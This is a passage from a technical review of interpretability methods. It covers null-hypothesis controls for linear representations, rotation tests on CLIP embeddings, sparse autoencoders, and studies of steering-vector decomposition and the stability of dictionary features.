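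The study of dead salmons suggests testing a property that isn't linearly readable from the input tokens, such as the units digit of a sum. The three models Kumar and colleagues studied were all trained, but each represents an operand as a single token, so an untrained network with random input vectors would assign each operand an arbitrary vector. In such a network, the units digit of the first operand would probably pass the ordinary permutation test, as the arbitrary classes do. The units digit of the answer should fail if all 10,000 sums are included, because the operands' contributions cancel. A network that passes the test for the answer's digit must combine the operands in a way that random weights are unlikely to produce.

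### Rotating every embedding separately

Some researchers look for structure in embeddings before choosing any concept, so they have no labels to shuffle. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. The paper tests the null hypothesis that the distribution of embeddings is rotationally invariant, meaning that it looks the same from every direction, as a spherical normal distribution does.

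Raw embeddings would almost always fail such a test because their variance is larger in some directions. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues take the SVD of the embedding matrix and keep each image's coordinates on the leading singular vectors, scaled to equal variance. They drop the first singular vector, which mostly reflects the mean. To simulate the null, they apply a separate random rotation to each image's coordinates, which keeps the length of every vector but makes its direction arbitrary.

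They compare the real and rotated data on two statistics. One is the average size of the excess kurtosis, which measures how much the tails of each coordinate's distribution differ from those of a normal distribution. A coordinate that is 1 for one image in a hundred and 0 for the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. The other is the Varimax score, which is based on the rotation that makes the coordinates as sparse as possible, with a few large values and many near zero.

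For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, both statistics lay far outside the range for rotated data. For images of pure noise, the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax, and for random vectors that had never passed through CLIP they were 0.55 and 0.60. The noise images are a useful control because they test the trained network on inputs without content. But their p-values rose as the researchers kept more singular vectors, which suggests that CLIP may impose a little structure even on noise.

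A significant result shows that the embeddings have preferred directions, but not that any of them corresponds to a named concept, since clusters of near-duplicate images or a few outliers would also break the symmetry. Zhao and colleagues note that the test doesn't handle structured noise. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out linear representation either. Suppose the brightness of an image is encoded perfectly along one direction, and brightness and every other coordinate are normally distributed. After scaling to equal variance, the embeddings are rotationally invariant, so the test can't detect the brightness direction, although a linear probe would predict brightness without error. Kurtosis can also miss a two-valued property, because the excess kurtosis along its direction is zero if the property is present in about 21 per cent of images.

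Rotating all the activations together is a very different control, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among nulls that take little compute. A shared rotation doesn't change the results of the centroid test or an unregularized linear probe, so it is useful only for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that a particular neuron detects a concept.

### What each null can rule out

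These controls and those in earlier sections preserve different properties, and a significant result against one of them supports a claim only about the properties that control destroys.

| Null | What it destroys | What it preserves | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among inputs | Every link between label and activation | Activations and class sizes | Label and activation are not independent |
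| Random class for each word or operand | The meaning of the classes | The identity of each word or operand, and how often it recurs | The real classes are easier to separate than arbitrary classes of the same items |
| Labels shuffled within groups, such as positions or topics | The link between label and activation inside each group | Differences between groups | The activation carries information about the label beyond the group |
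| Random word pairs | The relation between the paired words | The overall distribution of word vectors | The real pairs share a direction more than arbitrary pairs do |
| Random subspaces of equal rank | The choice of directions | The number of dimensions, but not the variance they hold | These directions matter more than the same number of arbitrary ones |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | Architecture, inputs and labels | Training raised the statistic |
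| Random weights above trained input vectors | What the layers learned | What the input vectors contain | The trained layers add to the input vectors |
| An earlier checkpoint from training | Whatever the network learned later | Whatever it had learned by then | The statistic rose during later training |
| One rotation shared by all activations | Alignment with individual coordinates | All distances, angles and linear readability | The coordinates themselves are special |
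| A separate rotation for each activation | All preferred directions | The length of each vector | Some directions are special, with or without a concept attached |

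## Features found without labels

The centroid test finds directions for whatever labels the researcher supplies, even arbitrary ones. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from activations alone, and researchers then check which concepts those directions match.

### How sparsity picks directions

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

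The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of nonnegative numbers, one for each learned feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x$, a sum of learned directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by the entries of $z$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, either with a threshold or by keeping only the $k$ largest. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while limiting or penalizing the number of active features. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

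Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe such a network in *Steering LLMs?* as a set of linear probes without known labels, because each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a probe. They use the decoder column as the feature's direction because it is what the feature contributes to the activation.

Sparsity makes particular directions stand out. Suppose four texts have the activations (2, 0), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) can rebuild each activation with one active feature, and no other pair of directions can. Principal components would miss at least one of these directions because they must be at right angles to each other.

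A sparse autoencoder returns directions for any data, including the activations of random networks, so the directions alone are no evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Agreement with directions found from labelled data would be evidence, because the autoencoder is trained without labels and can't have fitted them. A match would also mean that the concept's direction is useful for reconstructing the model's activations on ordinary text. The researcher still has to choose the best-matching feature and test it on data that wasn't used to choose it.

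### Looking for the concept inside a steering vector

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, turned this kind of agreement into a hypothesis test. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should recover the feature for that concept more often than chance. Shukla tested four steering methods at five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a total of 20 configurations. The test used 950 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and CryptoBench, which covers computer security.

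The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, or about four in 950. None of the 20 configurations was significantly above chance in a binomial test after Bonferroni correction.

The chance level depends on the size of the dictionary. If 16,384 features were in random order, the right feature would have a 20/16,384 (0.12 per cent) chance of being in the top 20, so we would expect about 1.2 successes in 950. The probability of four or more would be about 3 per cent, well above the 0.25 per cent threshold for significance after correction. With 65,536 features, however, the expected number would be 0.3, and four successes would be significant even after correction.

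Shukla mainly claims that there was nothing to discover, and a Bonferroni correction makes such a null result more likely. The recovery rate is therefore better evidence than the p-values, and it is quite decisive. In the example with 16,384 features, six successes would have been enough for significance, so the test would almost certainly have detected a true recovery rate as low as 2 per cent.

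Steering vectors that Shukla computed analytically seemed to align with some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent affected the model's behaviour most and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

### What the failure counts against

Besides linear representation, Shukla's prediction assumes that the dictionary has a feature for the concept, that the feature has the right label, and that the decomposition can find it.

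Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give two reasons why decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder gives misleading results. Steering vectors differ from the activations the autoencoder was trained on, and they can have meaningful negative components, which the encoder sets to zero. For example, suppose cats and dogs have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a steering vector for "cats, not dogs" is (1, −1). The encoder keeps the 1 and drops the −1. If the encoder has a threshold of 2 because activations in ordinary text have larger norms, it drops both.

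Negative components alone don't explain Shukla's result, because the concept that the vector promotes should have a positive component. The threshold could explain it if the decomposition used the encoder. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* had more success with another decomposition method, and reports several abstract features for refusal in Phi-3 Mini. From sycophancy vectors, it extracted single "truthful" features that were most active on the correct answer to 56.1 per cent of multiple-choice exam questions. The model itself answered 68.8 per cent correctly. These are selected examples, though, and don't give a recovery rate.

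A second difficulty is that most of the available feature labels were generated by language models from texts that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the topic tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

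Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked much better than steering with 100 random features and their automatic labels. On several forums it did about as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights, though not as well as asking the model to mention the topic. Part of the improvement over random features came from better labels and part from choosing good features, since the selected features also did better when both sets kept their automatic labels.

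A label may correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature but not the feature's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output, and finds that few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores on AxBench. Labels based on activating texts describe what a feature responds to, while gradient training optimizes a steering vector for its effect on the output. We should therefore expect a feature chosen by its label to differ from a trained steering vector, just as a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can.

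The dictionary may also lack the feature. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) notes that some concepts are split among several features and that niche ones may appear only in extremely large dictionaries. This seems especially relevant to specialized security concepts.

Shukla's result is therefore good evidence against treating a steering vector as the autoencoder's feature for the same concept, but weak evidence against linear representation. Lee and colleagues' definition requires only an accurate linear map from activation to concept, which can exist even when no single learned feature matches the concept. The formatting features also suggest a fault in the steering vectors, since a difference of means includes anything else that differs between the two sets of texts.

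A positive control would narrow down the cause by showing how often the method misses true matches. A researcher could mix a feature's own decoder direction with some formatting features and check whether the decomposition still ranks that feature in the top 20. Shukla's proposed protocol, Structural Specificity Testing, guards against false matches instead by comparing recovery with calibrated null baselines.

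### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from the opposite end, by assuming that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, which need not have names, and asking what autoencoders should then find. The postulate is

$$f(x)=A\,z(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's vector for text $x$, the columns of $A$ are $M$ directions, and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, all positive. The directions must also be different enough that no two sparse combinations give the same vector.

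By their first theorem, this description is essentially unique if every combination of $K$ features occurs in the texts and the features vary enough in strength. No other dictionary can then reproduce every vector exactly with fewer active features per text. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least twice as many active features for some texts, and one with the same number of directions and the same $K$ must be essentially the same.

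The theorem doesn't show that such a dictionary exists, and real text violates its condition. For example, any text about dogs is also about animals. When a child feature (dogs) is active only if its parent (animals) is, we can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and get the same vectors by making the parent feature more active to compensate. The directions are therefore not unique, although each feature is still active on the same texts.

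A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the common features. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

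1. Many features in a small dictionary recur in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and their narrower children.

The predictions are qualitative. If $p_j$ falls in proportion to $1/j^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem guarantees about $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. That is at most 64 for a dictionary of size 4,096 if $C$ is at least 1. The theory would therefore also be consistent with far less stability than the experiments found.

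An autoencoder could also miss features even if the postulate were true, because the theorem allows any method of working out which features are active, while an autoencoder uses a linear probe followed by a simple nonlinear step for each one. Linear probes can recover fewer features than unrestricted methods, and Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function doesn't help much.

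### Stability across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, mainly for search and comparison, and don't generate text. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million embeddings. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one match in the other dictionary.

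About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The table compares this with the share that recurred when the researchers retrained a dictionary of the same size from a different random start. They did this retraining only for Gemini.

| Dictionary size | Gemini: matched after retraining at the same size | Gemini: matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: matched in every larger dictionary |
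|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

With a dictionary size of 32,768, nearly half of Gemini's features failed to recur even when only the random initialization changed. Moving to larger dictionaries raised that share only slightly. Paulo and Belrose had also found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. The unstable features were mostly rare, as the theory predicts, but almost any method would estimate common patterns more reliably than rare ones.

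A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard. It allows an angle of 46 degrees, so a direction that mixes a parent and a child equally would match both. But chance can't explain the matches, because the best cosine among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would be only about 0.09. Chance matches at 0.7 would become common only if the embeddings were effectively confined to a few dozen dimensions.

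For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched across any two collections. Some of the collections overlap, but this range also covers pairs with no datasets in common, such as those with and without material from Wikipedia. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and typically about 1 per cent did.

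Peng and colleagues take the low figure for principal components as a sign that similarity between the datasets isn't the only reason for the overlap. However, principal components are an unstable baseline. When several directions have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate the components within the space they span. A component at equal angles to three old ones has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, which counts as no match even though the space is the same. Comparing components computed on two random halves of one dataset would show how much of the instability occurs without a change of dataset.

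Stability also doesn't show whether the features come from the model or the text. At size 131,072, about 11,000 features in one model had a counterpart in the other that was active on much the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Both models may have learned the same concepts, or any reasonable encoding of these texts may preserve the same patterns. An untrained embedding model would be a useful control.

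### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction contradicts a common observation, called feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting by the limited number of directions a dictionary has. Suppose that texts about pets are always about either dogs or cats. With one direction, a dictionary learns a general pet feature. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately, so the broad feature returns.

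They found this pattern in the Gemini embeddings for words beginning with "a". In the dictionary of size 2,048, the best single feature for these words was active on only 24 per cent of those beginning with "ab" and 34 per cent of those beginning with "ap". In the dictionary of size 131,072, the best feature was active on 95 and 93 per cent.

But Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, rather than from the size of the dictionary. They allowed 32 active features per text in the small dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the broad feature no longer disappeared.

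This confound also affects their wider test, which used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they chose the single feature that identified it best on half the data and scored it on the other half. At every level, the highest average score came from one of the two largest dictionaries, which were also the only ones with 128 active features.

### Stable features need not match names

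A dictionary can be stable without matching the concepts that people name. Suppose a model has 100 orthogonal directions of equal length for kinds of fruit, and the steering vector for "fruit" is their sum, so its cosine with each direction is 0.1. Every new dictionary might recover the same 100 directions, giving perfect stability, but none of those directions would be the feature for "fruit". In the earlier comparison with HowNet, learned atoms seldom matched the experts' units of meaning one to one, which suggests that such mismatches are common.

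Shukla's result is compatible with the stability results because Shukla asked whether steering vectors contain features with particular names, while the first two predictions of Peng and colleagues compare learned features only with one another. The models also differ, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on language model activations.

Their test on hierarchies does involve named concepts, but it is easier to pass than Shukla's. They search the whole dictionary for the feature that best identifies a category, and measure only how well it detects that category. Shukla started from a concept's designated feature and tested whether a vector that changes behaviour points towards it. A feature for "words beginning with ab" could pass their test and fail Shukla's.

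For a concept such as the units digit, a researcher could compare the two approaches by measuring how much of the centroid subspace a few dictionary directions span. The researcher should use a dictionary trained on other texts and choose the directions on separate problems. Arbitrary classes of operands would be the baseline, because their centroids also favour the high-variance directions that a dictionary is likely to cover. If spanning the digit subspace took far fewer dictionary directions than spanning the arbitrary ones, the labels and the autoencoder would have led independently to the same structure.
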